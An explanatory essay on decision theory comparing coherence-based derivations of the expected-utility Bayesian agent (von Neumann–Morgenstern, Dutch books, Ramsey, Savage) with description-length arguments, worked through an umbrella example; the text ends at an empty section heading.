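# Two derivations of the Bayesian agent: from coherent preferences and from description length

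## What does each argument start from, and what is it meant to prove?

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, updates them by conditioning on what it observes, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have long used this agent as a model of rational choice under uncertainty, and they have derived it in two ways.

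The coherence route starts from an agent's preferences, bets or choices and requires them to be consistent with one another. It is meant to prove that anyone who meets this requirement behaves like a Bayesian agent, even if they have never thought about probability. The description-length route starts from the number of bits needed to write something down and works out what follows from minimizing that number. Probabilities enter because giving an item a short code amounts to giving it a high probability. Whether utilities also enter depends on what is being described, which differs between arguments.

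### Acts, states and outcomes

Suppose an agent leaving the house can take an umbrella or leave it behind. Decision theorists split this choice into states, acts and outcomes. A state is a way the world may be, here rain or no rain, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. The numbers below are the agent's probabilities for the states and its utilities for the outcomes. A utility measures how much the agent wants one outcome relative to the others.

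| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry with umbrella (0.8) | dry with umbrella (0.8) | 0.8 |
| Leave it | wet (0) | dry and unburdened (1) | 0.7 |

If act A leads to outcome A(s) in state s, its expected utility is EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A(s)), summed over the states. Leaving the umbrella scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Taking it scores 0.8 whatever the weather, so the agent takes it. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella scores 1 − p, so the two acts tie at p = 0.2, and the agent leaves it when p is lower. "Expected" has a technical meaning here, because leaving the umbrella yields either 1 or 0, never 0.7.

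In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz requires each outcome in the table to include everything that matters to the agent, which is why "dry" appears above in two versions. He also requires the states not to depend on the acts. The umbrella example meets this requirement, since taking an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. A student who uses "will pass" and "won't pass" as the states violates it. She will conclude that there is no point in studying, because not studying is more fun in either column, but her table leaves out the effect of studying on passing.

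Outcomes can be described in too much detail. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a looks inconsistent, but the cycle disappears if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma reports the worry that outcomes can always be redescribed this way to remove an apparent inconsistency, so conditions on preferences would rule out very little. Several of the remedies she discusses limit when two outcomes may count as different.

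Preference is a relation between options. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y. If it also weakly prefers Y to X, it is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices, while many economists identify it with the choices or the disposition to make them. This difference matters for completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. On the economists' reading, completeness needs almost no further assumption, because a person who must choose will choose something. On the philosophers' reading, completeness can fail, because the agent may have no judgement about how two options compare.

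The utilities in the table can be measured using lotteries, which assign a known probability to each outcome. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring how much a person wants a middling outcome by finding a lottery between a better and a worse outcome that the person likes exactly as much. We can set "wet" at 0 and "dry and unburdened" at 1. If the agent is indifferent between being dry with an umbrella for certain and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of being dry and unburdened and a 0.2 chance of getting wet, then "dry with umbrella" has utility 0.8. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. With utilities of 5 for "wet", 13 for "dry with umbrella" and 15 for "dry and unburdened", taking the umbrella scores 13 and leaving it scores 12, so the agent makes the same choice.

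The agent is Bayesian because it has probabilities and changes them by conditioning, which means keeping only the possibilities that fit an observation and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose it looks out of the window before deciding and sees a clear sky, which it thinks has a probability of 0.2 on mornings before rain and 0.6 on other mornings. Rain with a clear sky had probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and no rain with a clear sky had probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the new probability of rain is 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the agent leaves the umbrella. But as Schwarz notes, "Bayesian" usually means only that a theory involves degrees of belief, and a statistician can be Bayesian in that sense without using a utility function.

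### Being a maximiser: description, duty and mechanism

The sentence "this agent maximises expected utility" can carry three separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

It may mean that one can describe the agent as a maximiser, with some probabilities and utilities under which the agent always picks an option with the highest expected utility. A representation theorem proves this much for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Thoma stresses that the theorem allows other descriptions of the same preferences. A person who follows the rule "take the umbrella if the forecast gives more than a 20 per cent chance of rain" counts as a maximiser in this sense without ever calculating an expected utility. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* (2025), grant that the probabilities and utilities a theorem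 yields may be quite disconnected from what the agent believes and wants. They still think that inference to the best explanation favours treating those probabilities and utilities as the agent's real beliefs and desires.

The claim may instead be that the agent ought to maximise expected utility. What this demands depends on what utility is. Realists, in Thoma's terms, take utility to be a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire. Constructivists take it to be a convenient summary of preferences that already satisfy the axioms. Suppose someone accepts the 0.3 chance of rain and leaves the umbrella at home. If their desire to be dry with an umbrella really stands at 0.8, the realist can call the choice a mistake. The constructivist can only infer that the utility was at most 0.7, and will find fault only if the choice conflicts with the person's other preferences. On the constructivist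 view, the advice to maximise expected utility amounts to advice to keep one's preferences consistent.

The remaining reading is a claim about mechanism, that the agent stores probabilities and utilities, uses them to calculate the expected utility of each act, and chooses the act with the highest. Decision theorists often say they are not making this claim. The article *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. Thoma adds that the theory could be right about which acts are rational and still be a bad guide, if people who try to calculate do worse than people who rely on rules of thumb.

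A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history of observations and actions. Finding the best one can also take a lot of computation. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) study choice under limited computing resources. They point out that efficient algorithms find the best policy in a known Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the agent can see the current state. No efficient algorithm finds the exact best policy when the process is unknown or only partly visible.

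### Measuring a description in bits

Suppose the agent keeps a weather diary in binary, with a codeword for each day. A sensible code gives more common weather a shorter codeword. The ideal code for a probability distribution q gives item x a code length of −log₂ q(x) bits. An item with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and halving the probability adds one more. If the probability of rain is 0.3, a rainy day takes 1.74 bits and a dry day 0.51. Each codeword must be a whole number of bits long, but a code that encodes many days together can get arbitrarily close to these lengths on average.

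Entropy is the average code length when the code fits the distribution the items come from. For the diary, it is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.88 bits a day. Cross-entropy is the average code length when the code fits a different distribution. A diarist who wrongly thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely uses 1 bit every day, so the cross-entropy is 1 bit a day.

The difference, about 0.12 bits a day, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed when using the code for the wrong distribution. For a true distribution p and a code built for q, it equals Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls −log q(x) the surprise of an observer with beliefs q at seeing x, which makes the KL divergence the observer's average excess surprise from having the wrong beliefs. It is never negative, and it is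 zero only when the two distributions are the same. It can also change when p and q are swapped. A diarist who uses the code for 0.3 in a town where it rains half the time needs 0.126 extra bits a day, compared with 0.119 for the opposite mistake.

Kolmogorov complexity does not require a probability distribution. The complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, which is a computer that can run any program. For example, if a diary covers a million days in which rain and dry weather strictly alternate, a program can print the pair "rain, dry" 500,000 times, using 19 bits for that number plus a fixed amount for the loop. A diary filled in by tossing a fair coin almost certainly has no such short program. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, because there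 are too few programs that short. Switching to another universal computer changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

### The coherence route in outline

Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, sets out the coherence route in two steps. The first is a representation theorem, which shows that an agent who does not maximise expected utility must violate some axiom on preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved such a theorem for lotteries with known probabilities, and Leonard Savage later proved one that also derives the probabilities from preferences. The second step is an argument that an agent who violates the axioms does worse than it could have. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with C. It will pay a penny to swap C for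 B, another to swap B for A and a third to get C back. This series of trades is called a money pump. The agent found each trade acceptable, but it ends up with what it had at the start, less three pence. (An agent that foresees the whole series will not be caught this way, but Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes another series that catches even that agent.) A Dutch book exploits incoherent odds in a similar way. Someone who thinks 30p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 80p is a fair price for one that pays £1 if it does not, will pay £1.10 for two tickets that together are certain to return £1. Both examples use money only as an illustration. They are meant to show that the agent follows a dominated strategy, one for which some available alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

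### Four things one might shorten

Description-length arguments all measure length in bits, but they sometimes have little else in common. Depending on the argument, the thing being shortened may be a record of data, the outcomes of an agent's actions, an observer's account of the agent's behaviour, or the program that the agent runs. Kolmogorov complexity can apply to any of these, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

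In statistics, the minimum description length principle starts from observed data. As Cosma Shalizi summarises it in the notebook entry *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, one should pick the model that gives the shortest total description, which is the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. Suppose the diary shows 30 rainy days in 100. A model that treats each day as a fair coin toss takes 100 bits. A model with a 0.3 chance of rain takes 88 bits for the data and about 7 more to specify which of the 101 whole percentages it uses, so its total of 95 is shorter. For 3 rainy days in 10, the coin model is shorter, at 10 bits, because the fitted model takes about 9 for the data and between 3 and 4 to specify one of the 11 possible frequencies. Each comparison holds the data fixed and varies only the model. An argument of this kind is meant to show how to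 predict, and it doesn't refer to what anyone wants.

When the code is for outcomes, it stays fixed and the agent changes the world to suit it. Levine describes agents that have a goal distribution, which assigns higher probability to the outcomes the agent prefers. A creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The umbrella agent would have a short codeword for "dry and unburdened", a somewhat longer one for "dry with umbrella" and a long one for "wet", and it would choose the act whose outcomes have the shortest codewords on average. Such arguments are meant to show that, with suitable codewords, choosing this way is the same as maximising expected utility. They assume a code that expresses what the agent wants, which can't be obtained from a good weather diary.

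The argument from description length starts with an observer who wants a short account of what the agent does. Ortega and colleagues distinguish between listing the agent's action in every contingency and stating an objective that its policy optimises. If forecasts come in whole percentages from 0 to 100, a list of the umbrella agent's choices takes 101 bits, one for each forecast. Stating the objective takes three utilities and an instruction to maximise, and the same utilities may also account for what the agent does about hats and taxis. They also note that one can construct, for any policy, some quantity that it optimises, so the observer has to check whether stating the objective takes fewer bits than the list. Arguments of this kind are meant to establish when it is reasonable to call something an agent with goals. The bits measure the observer's description, so the agent itself need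 not contain a code or a utility function.

Another kind of argument concerns the agent's own program. One can limit the program's length, find which program within that limit performs best, and then check whether it works like a Bayesian agent. Ortega and colleagues mention a related approach, bounded optimality, which restricts the computational complexity of the programs that carry out a policy. The length of the program and the length of an observer's account of the agent can differ in either direction. An agent that stores all 101 umbrella choices in a table has a long program, but an observer can still describe it in one line as maximising expected utility. An agent that only checks whether the forecast exceeds 20 per cent makes the same choices with a very short program that contains no utilities and no averaging. Of the four kinds of argument, only the kind about the program bears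 directly on whether the agent chooses by computing and maximising expected utility.

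## How do consistent preferences give a utility function when the probabilities are known?

The simplest representation theorem concerns an agent that already knows the relevant probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated it in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and added a proof to the second edition in 1947. If the agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies four axioms, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

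Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that sensible people maximise the average of a utility. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* calls his hypothesis formally identical to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but they derived the utility and the averaging from preferences over lotteries, while Bernoulli assumed both.

### The four axioms

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. L ≽ M means the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M means it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M means it is indifferent between them. An outcome counts as a lottery that yields it with probability 1. The mixture αL + (1 − α)N gives each outcome α times its probability in L plus 1 − α times its probability in N.

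| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | If M ranks strictly between L and N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse. | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 |
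| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. | L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N, for every N and every α above 0 and up to 1 |

Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth axiom, Reduction, which requires the agent to treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates it. When a lottery is defined as a list of probabilities, as it is here, the two lotteries are the same object, so Reduction holds automatically.

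The strict signs in the continuity axiom keep it from conflicting with independence. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Li's continuity axiom applies whenever L ≽ M ≽ N and L ≻ N, so M may be L itself. In that case some mixture of L with the worse lottery N would have to be better than L, which independence rules out. So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms as printed. A Lean proof confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but doesn't guarantee that any interesting agent satisfies them. Requiring L ≻ M ≻ N instead removes the conflict, and the same proof strategy works.

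### From a ranking to a number

The proof first picks out a best outcome B and a worst outcome W, which exist because a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has a top and a bottom. In the umbrella example, B is "dry and unburdened" and W is "wet". (If the agent is indifferent between B and W, it is indifferent between everything, and every outcome can have utility 0.)

Next, the proof shows that a higher chance of B is better when the alternative is W. Compare a 0.9 chance of B with a 0.7 chance. The two lotteries share a 0.7 chance of B and a 0.1 chance of W. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, which goes to B in the first and to W in the second. Since the agent prefers B to W, independence implies that it prefers the first lottery. The same argument works for any two chances.

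If an outcome x ranks strictly between B and W, a mixture of B and W is worse than x when the chance of B is 0 and better when it is 1. Raising the chance of B improves the mixture, so there is a threshold between the chances that are too low and those high enough to make the mixture better than x. If the mixture at the threshold were better than x, then by continuity it would still be better with a little more of W mixed in. A chance below the threshold would then be high enough, which is a contradiction. A parallel argument shows that the mixture at the threshold can't be worse than x, so by completeness the agent is indifferent between the two. Only one chance gives indifference, because any higher chance makes the mixture strictly better and any lower one makes it strictly worse. This chance is defined as the utility u(x), with u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0.

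The umbrella agent is indifferent between "dry with umbrella" and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, so u("dry with umbrella") = 0.8.

The last step extends these numbers to every lottery. Suppose a colleague might have a spare umbrella, so the agent has a 0.5 chance of being dry with an umbrella, a 0.3 chance of being dry and unburdened, and a 0.2 chance of getting wet. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if we replace "dry with umbrella" in this lottery with the 80/20 gamble it likes equally well. The new lottery has only two outcomes, the best with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the worst with probability 0.3. So the agent likes the original lottery exactly as much as leaving the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 0.3.

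In general, one can replace the outcomes of a lottery L one at a time, using transitivity to link the successive indifferences. This ends with

L ~ U(L) · B + (1 − U(L)) · W, where U(L) = Σ p(x) · u(x).

The sum is both the expected utility of L and a chance of getting the best outcome, B. Since the agent prefers higher chances of B, it prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

The converse, which is easier to prove, is that anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function satisfies all four axioms. The axioms are therefore equivalent to ranking lotteries by expected utility, and rejecting expected utility for lotteries means rejecting at least one axiom. The post *Why you must maximize expected utility* concludes that anyone with a consistent direction in which they try to steer the future must be an expected utility maximiser. This conclusion is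 only as well supported as the axioms, which writers often try to defend with money pumps.

### Why the utilities are averaged

Completeness and transitivity rank the lotteries, and continuity helps match each lottery to a chance of the best outcome. Without independence, that chance need not be an average of the utilities of the lottery's outcomes.

Suppose an agent scores "wet" 0, "dry with umbrella" 0.64 and "dry and unburdened" 1, and ranks lotteries by their average score minus the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. This ranking is complete and transitive because every lottery gets a single number, and continuous because the number changes smoothly with the probabilities. If the agent has a chance q of being dry and unburdened and otherwise gets wet, the number is q − q(1 − q) = q². When q is 0.8, the number is 0.64, so this agent is also indifferent between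 the umbrella and the 80/20 gamble.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the umbrella or gets wet. The average score is 0.32 and the variance is about 0.10, so the lottery is worth about 0.22. Replacing the umbrella with the 80/20 gamble leaves a 0.4 chance of being dry and unburdened, and this second lottery is worth only 0.16. The agent strictly prefers the first lottery, although independence would make it indifferent. Averaging the utilities 0.8 and 0 gives 0.4 for both lotteries, so these averages don't reflect the agent's preference. Many people's choices in Maurice Allais's examples also appear to violate independence.

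The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies even to a choice that the agent faces only once. It does not rely on the long-run argument that people sometimes give for averaging, that a gamble repeated many times will probably have an average payoff close to its expected payoff. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case where that argument fails. A start-up has a 20 per cent chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing, so on average it doubles the investor's money. An investor who stakes everything on such a venture ten times in a row is almost certain to go bankrupt. Under the theorem, the investor can refuse the start-up, because utility need not be proportional to money.

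### A priority that no single utility can represent

Suppose the agent is carrying an irreplaceable manuscript that rain would destroy. It always chooses the lottery with the lowest chance of getting wet. If two lotteries have exactly the same chance of getting wet, it chooses the one with the higher chance of being unburdened. Philosophers call this a lexical priority because dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only if the first letters match.

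An agent might prefer "dry and unburdened" to "dry with umbrella", and both to "wet", but rather carry the umbrella than accept any chance of getting wet, even one in a billion. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they violate continuity. A gamble between "dry and unburdened" and "wet" is worse than the umbrella unless the chance of "dry and unburdened" is 1, in which case it is better. The umbrella's utility in the proof is the chance at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the umbrella, and here there is no such chance.

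Two utility functions used in order can still represent the preferences. The first gives 0 to "wet" and 1 to both dry outcomes. The second gives 1 to "dry and unburdened" and 0 to the others. The agent maximises the expected value of the first and uses the expected value of the second only to break ties. With finitely many outcomes, any preferences that satisfy the other three axioms can be represented this way, though it may take more than two utility functions. Independence still makes each function's value for a gamble the probability-weighted average of its values for the outcomes, and adding continuity reduces the list to one function.

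The second utility rarely affects a choice, because two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk. Someone who crosses a busy road to buy a newspaper accepts a small extra risk of death for a small benefit, so their preferences do not give staying alive this kind of priority over everything else, even if they claim to.

### What the numbers measure

The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, but nothing else about it is. Suppose another function v represents the same preferences. Since the agent is indifferent between the umbrella and the 80/20 gamble, v must give the umbrella 0.8 · v(B) + 0.2 · v(W). The same reasoning applies to every outcome x, so

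v(x) = v(W) + (v(B) − v(W)) · u(x).

The only utility functions that represent the same preferences as u are those obtained by multiplying u by a positive number and adding a constant. The alternative utilities of 5, 13 and 15 come from multiplying by 10 and adding 5. Squaring 0, 0.8 and 1 gives 0, 0.64 and 1, which still rank the three outcomes correctly, but an agent with the squared utilities would prefer the 80/20 gamble to the umbrella.

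*Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (Wallace, 2002) states the same point as a rule about ratios. Given the probabilities, an indifference fixes the ratio between two differences in value. Here the ratio is (13 − 5) / (15 − 5) = 0.8, and it is the same on every scale. Because each agent's scale is arbitrary, the theorem provides no way to add one person's utility to another's or to tell which of them wants an umbrella more.

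The utilities in this derivation come entirely from choices between risks and are not amounts of satisfaction. Suppose someone prefers £100 for certain to a 20 per cent chance of £1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* represents this with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000, which give the gamble an expected utility of 0.8, less than the 1 for the certain £100. Economists usually say that money has declining marginal utility for this person, meaning that each further pound adds less than the one before. Schwarz finds this a strange account of satisfaction, because a person could value every pound as much as the last and still dislike risk. The utilities would be the same in either case, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

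Several economists made the same distinction. Savage warned against confusing this function with what he called "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Kenneth Arrow thought that measuring utility on such a scale made no sense without risk. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes both, along with Peter Wakker's observation that game theorists also use the function as a unit of exchange between players, a use he considers open to dispute. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose mathematical expectation can legitimately be calculated. On that definition, we can use the 0.8 to predict which gambles the agent will accept, but it is weak evidence of how much the agent enjoys staying dry under an umbrella.

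### The probabilities are inputs

The theorem takes the probabilities in every lottery as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as objective chances, like those of a fair die. But people rarely all accept the same probabilities for the weather, and the 0.3 in the umbrella example was the agent's own degree of belief. The theorem doesn't explain where that number came from or establish whether the agent should have one at all. Fishburn, reviewing theories of subjective expected utility, notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory bypasses subjective probability, although Savage later used it in a proof that derives such probabilities.

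The theorem also places no condition on learning. When the umbrella agent sees a clear sky, conditioning lowers its probability of rain to 0.125. Suppose the agent instead raises the probability to 0.9 and takes the umbrella. It still satisfies all four axioms, because they concern how it ranks lotteries with given probabilities, and it still ranks those by expected utility.

Wallace points out that the equation linking probabilities and utilities can also be solved for the probabilities. If the utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the agent is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it, its probability of no rain must be 0.8. But the utilities came from gambles with known chances, so this method, unlike Savage's theorem, works only if the agent already accepts the chances of some events, such as coin tosses.

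## How can preferences reveal an agent's probabilities as well?

Most decisions do not come with known chances, so an observer has to infer an agent's probabilities from its behaviour. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, proposed looking at the bets the agent would accept. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains today and nothing if it stays dry. If the agent is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 30p, its probability of rain is 0.3. *Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) recounts that de Finetti opened his treatise with the sentence "Probability does not exist". He meant that there are only people's degrees of belief and the constraints that keep them coherent.

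### The price of incoherent odds

An agent that can name any prices it likes may choose ones that guarantee it a loss. Suppose it prices a ticket that pays 1 if it rains at 0.30, and a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry at 0.60. A bookmaker can buy both for 0.90. The agent must then pay out 1 on one of them, so it loses 0.10 whatever the weather.

The Dutch book theorem extends this to all the basic rules of probability. No probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. If an agent's prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and may also have to pay out on it. An agent that prices a certainty at 0.95 will sell a ticket on it for 0.95 and have to pay 1. For the addition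 rule, suppose a day can't bring both rain and snow, and the agent prices rain at 0.3, snow at 0.1 and "rain or snow" at 0.5. The bookmaker sells it the combined ticket for 0.5 and buys the two separate tickets for 0.4 in total. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses 0.1 whatever the weather.

Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If the prices are probabilities, each ticket costs exactly its expected payout, so any finite collection of tickets has an expected gain of zero. A collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain, so none exists. Combining the two results, DeBrota and Love (2021) state in *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* that an agent's ticket prices are coherent if and only if they satisfy the rules of probability. The converse matters because if every set of prices led to a sure loss, avoiding a sure loss would be no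 reason to prefer probabilities.

These theorems support a conclusion about rational belief only if we assume a good deal about how the agent values bets. The bookmaker's scheme against an agent that violates the addition rule works only if the agent will accept together the bets it finds acceptable separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home. They might stake $2 on either of two bets but refuse to stake $2 on both, since losing both would mean walking. The usual remedy is to state the stakes in utility instead of money and assume that the utilities of separate bets add up. The values of monetary bets add up roughly when the sums are small, which is why de Finetti limited the stakes, although Ramsey noticed that people may not bother with very small sums. Large stakes are a problem for anyone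 who wants their wealth to grow over many bets, because the amount they can afford to risk on one bet depends on the others.

A more awkward objection is that the agent can refuse to bet. It might also meet a bookmaker who takes the other side of every bet, which guarantees the agent a profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. If incoherent prices were bad only because they risk losing money, they would be harmless to an agent that never met a hostile bookmaker.

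Ramsey's better complaint was that the choices of someone who breaks the rules of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". A ticket that pays £1 if it rains and a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry together guarantee £1. The agent who prices them at 30p and 60p values a guaranteed £1 at 90p when it comes as two tickets and at £1 when it comes as a coin. Many philosophers now read the Dutch book as exposing this inconsistency, which would exist even if nobody offered a bet. This reading still assumes that the agent values a package at the sum of its parts. It also fits some cases poorly. Someone who can't tell whether a complicated formula is a logical truth may reasonably be 50 per cent confident in it, but if it is one, their price of 0.5 exposes them to a sure loss.

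The argument also assumes part of its conclusion. In the standard version, a bet is fair if its expected value is zero, and the agent calculates that value by weighting rain by its price and dry weather by 1 minus that price. For the agent above, buying the rain ticket at 0.30 has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. If the agent instead weighted dry weather by its price of 0.60, the expected value would be 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the ticket would look underpriced. Brian Hedden pointed out that the premise linking beliefs to fair bets therefore already requires the two weights to add up to 1.

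Ramsey's method of measuring probabilities avoided money. He began with an ethically neutral proposition, meaning one that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If the agent is indifferent between "dry if heads, wet if tails" and "wet if heads, dry if tails", its probability of heads is one half. The observer can then use gambles on the coin to find outcomes halfway between others in value, and repeat this to build a utility scale. With that scale, the observer can work out the probability of rain from the agent's other preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, this definition also presupposes that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls the representation theorem that Ramsey sketched somewhat incomplete and offers one that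 does not need ethically neutral propositions.

### The same theorem in a market

In finance, an arbitrage is a combination of trades that makes a riskless profit. Suppose, ignoring interest, that a share in an umbrella manufacturer costs £100 today and will be worth £120 if it rains and £95 if it stays dry. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains sells for 30p. A trader sells 25 tickets for £7.50 and buys one share, at a net cost of £92.50. If it rains, the share is worth £120 and the trader pays out £25, leaving £95. If it stays dry, the trader pays nothing and has a share worth £95. The trader therefore makes £2.50 either way. The arbitrage disappears only if the tickets cost 20p, and 0.2 is also the probability of rain that makes the share's expected value equal its price, since 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 95 = 100.

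Albanese proves the general result for a finite number of states. No combination of trades gives a gain in some state without a loss in any other if and only if some set of positive weights on the states makes the expected gain from every trade zero. This condition is a little stricter than the one in the Dutch book theorem. An agent that gives away tickets on rain because it prices them at 0 isn't sure to lose, since it may not rain. But the agent can lose and can't win, so a trader would count this as an arbitrage. Albanese's condition rules this out, so every state gets a probability above zero. Abraham Wald's theorem about dominated choices uses similar geometry.

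The market price of 0.2 need not be anyone's degree of belief. If most traders are poorer on rainy days, they will pay extra for a ticket that pays out when it rains, so the price will reflect both how likely rain is and how much they would need the money then.

The same kind of coherence applies to utilities. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, starts with one utility function for acts and another for outcomes, and considers weighted combinations of acts. The two functions are coherent if, whenever one combination has at least as much utility as another in every state, the agent also values it at least as highly overall. Cassese proves that the functions are coherent if and only if the value of each act is its expected utility, apart from an extra term that can arise when utilities are unbounded. The result needs few assumptions about which acts are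 available, but it assumes two numerical utility functions, so deriving the numbers from preferences alone requires a different theorem.

### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage proved a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that starts with an agent's ranking of acts and assumes no chances. He derived the agent's probabilities first, then used them to derive its utilities. Wallace calls this order technically more complex than starting with utilities, but far more satisfactory as a foundation.

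Savage's axioms require a complete and transitive ranking of acts in which the agent prefers at least one act to another. They also include the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Suppose the umbrella agent plans to catch a train, and a strike would keep it at home whether or not it had packed an umbrella. Its preference between packing and not packing should then depend only on what happens if there is no strike, and not on how pleasant a day at home would be. The principle is the counterpart of the independence axiom for lotteries, with an event in place of a known probability.

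The proof then ranks events by the agent's preferences between bets that offer the same prize. If the agent prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if there is a frost, it considers rain more probable than frost. Another axiom requires this ranking to be the same for any prize the agent wants, such as a bicycle instead of £10.

The sure-thing principle gives this ranking its additive structure. Suppose the agent would rather bet on rain than on snow, and consider a third event, fog, that can't occur with either. A bet on "rain or fog" and a bet on "snow or fog" both pay the prize in fog. By the sure-thing principle, the agent's preference between them stays the same if neither pays in fog, which reduces them to bets on rain and on snow. The agent must therefore consider "rain or fog" more probable than "snow or fog". Probabilities have the same property, because adding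 the probability of fog to those of rain and snow doesn't change which is larger.

A ranking with the additive property is not enough to fix the agent's numerical probabilities. If the only states are rain and dry weather, and the agent thinks dry weather more probable, any probability of rain below 0.5 fits. With five or more states, some rankings with this property fit no probability function.

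Savage dealt with this by requiring that, whenever the agent strictly prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing the outcome of either act in just one of them would not reverse the preference. A coin that the agent could toss any number of times would meet this requirement. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the agent is indifferent about which one it bets on. If it would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, its probability of rain lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or between about 0.2998 and 0.3008. With twenty tosses, the gap is less than one in a million. Only one number is consistent with every such comparison, so the probability is unique. The agent does not need to be told that the coin is fair, because its indifference between the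 sequences is part of its own preferences.

Once the events have probabilities, an act is also a lottery. Leaving the umbrella gives the outcome "wet" with probability 0.3 and "dry and unburdened" with probability 0.7. Savage proved that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same probabilities to the same outcomes, and that its preferences between the resulting lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem then gives a utility function, again with an arbitrary zero and unit. A final axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. It says that the agent doesn't prefer one act to another if it prefers every outcome of the second act to the first act itself.

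### What the agent has to rank

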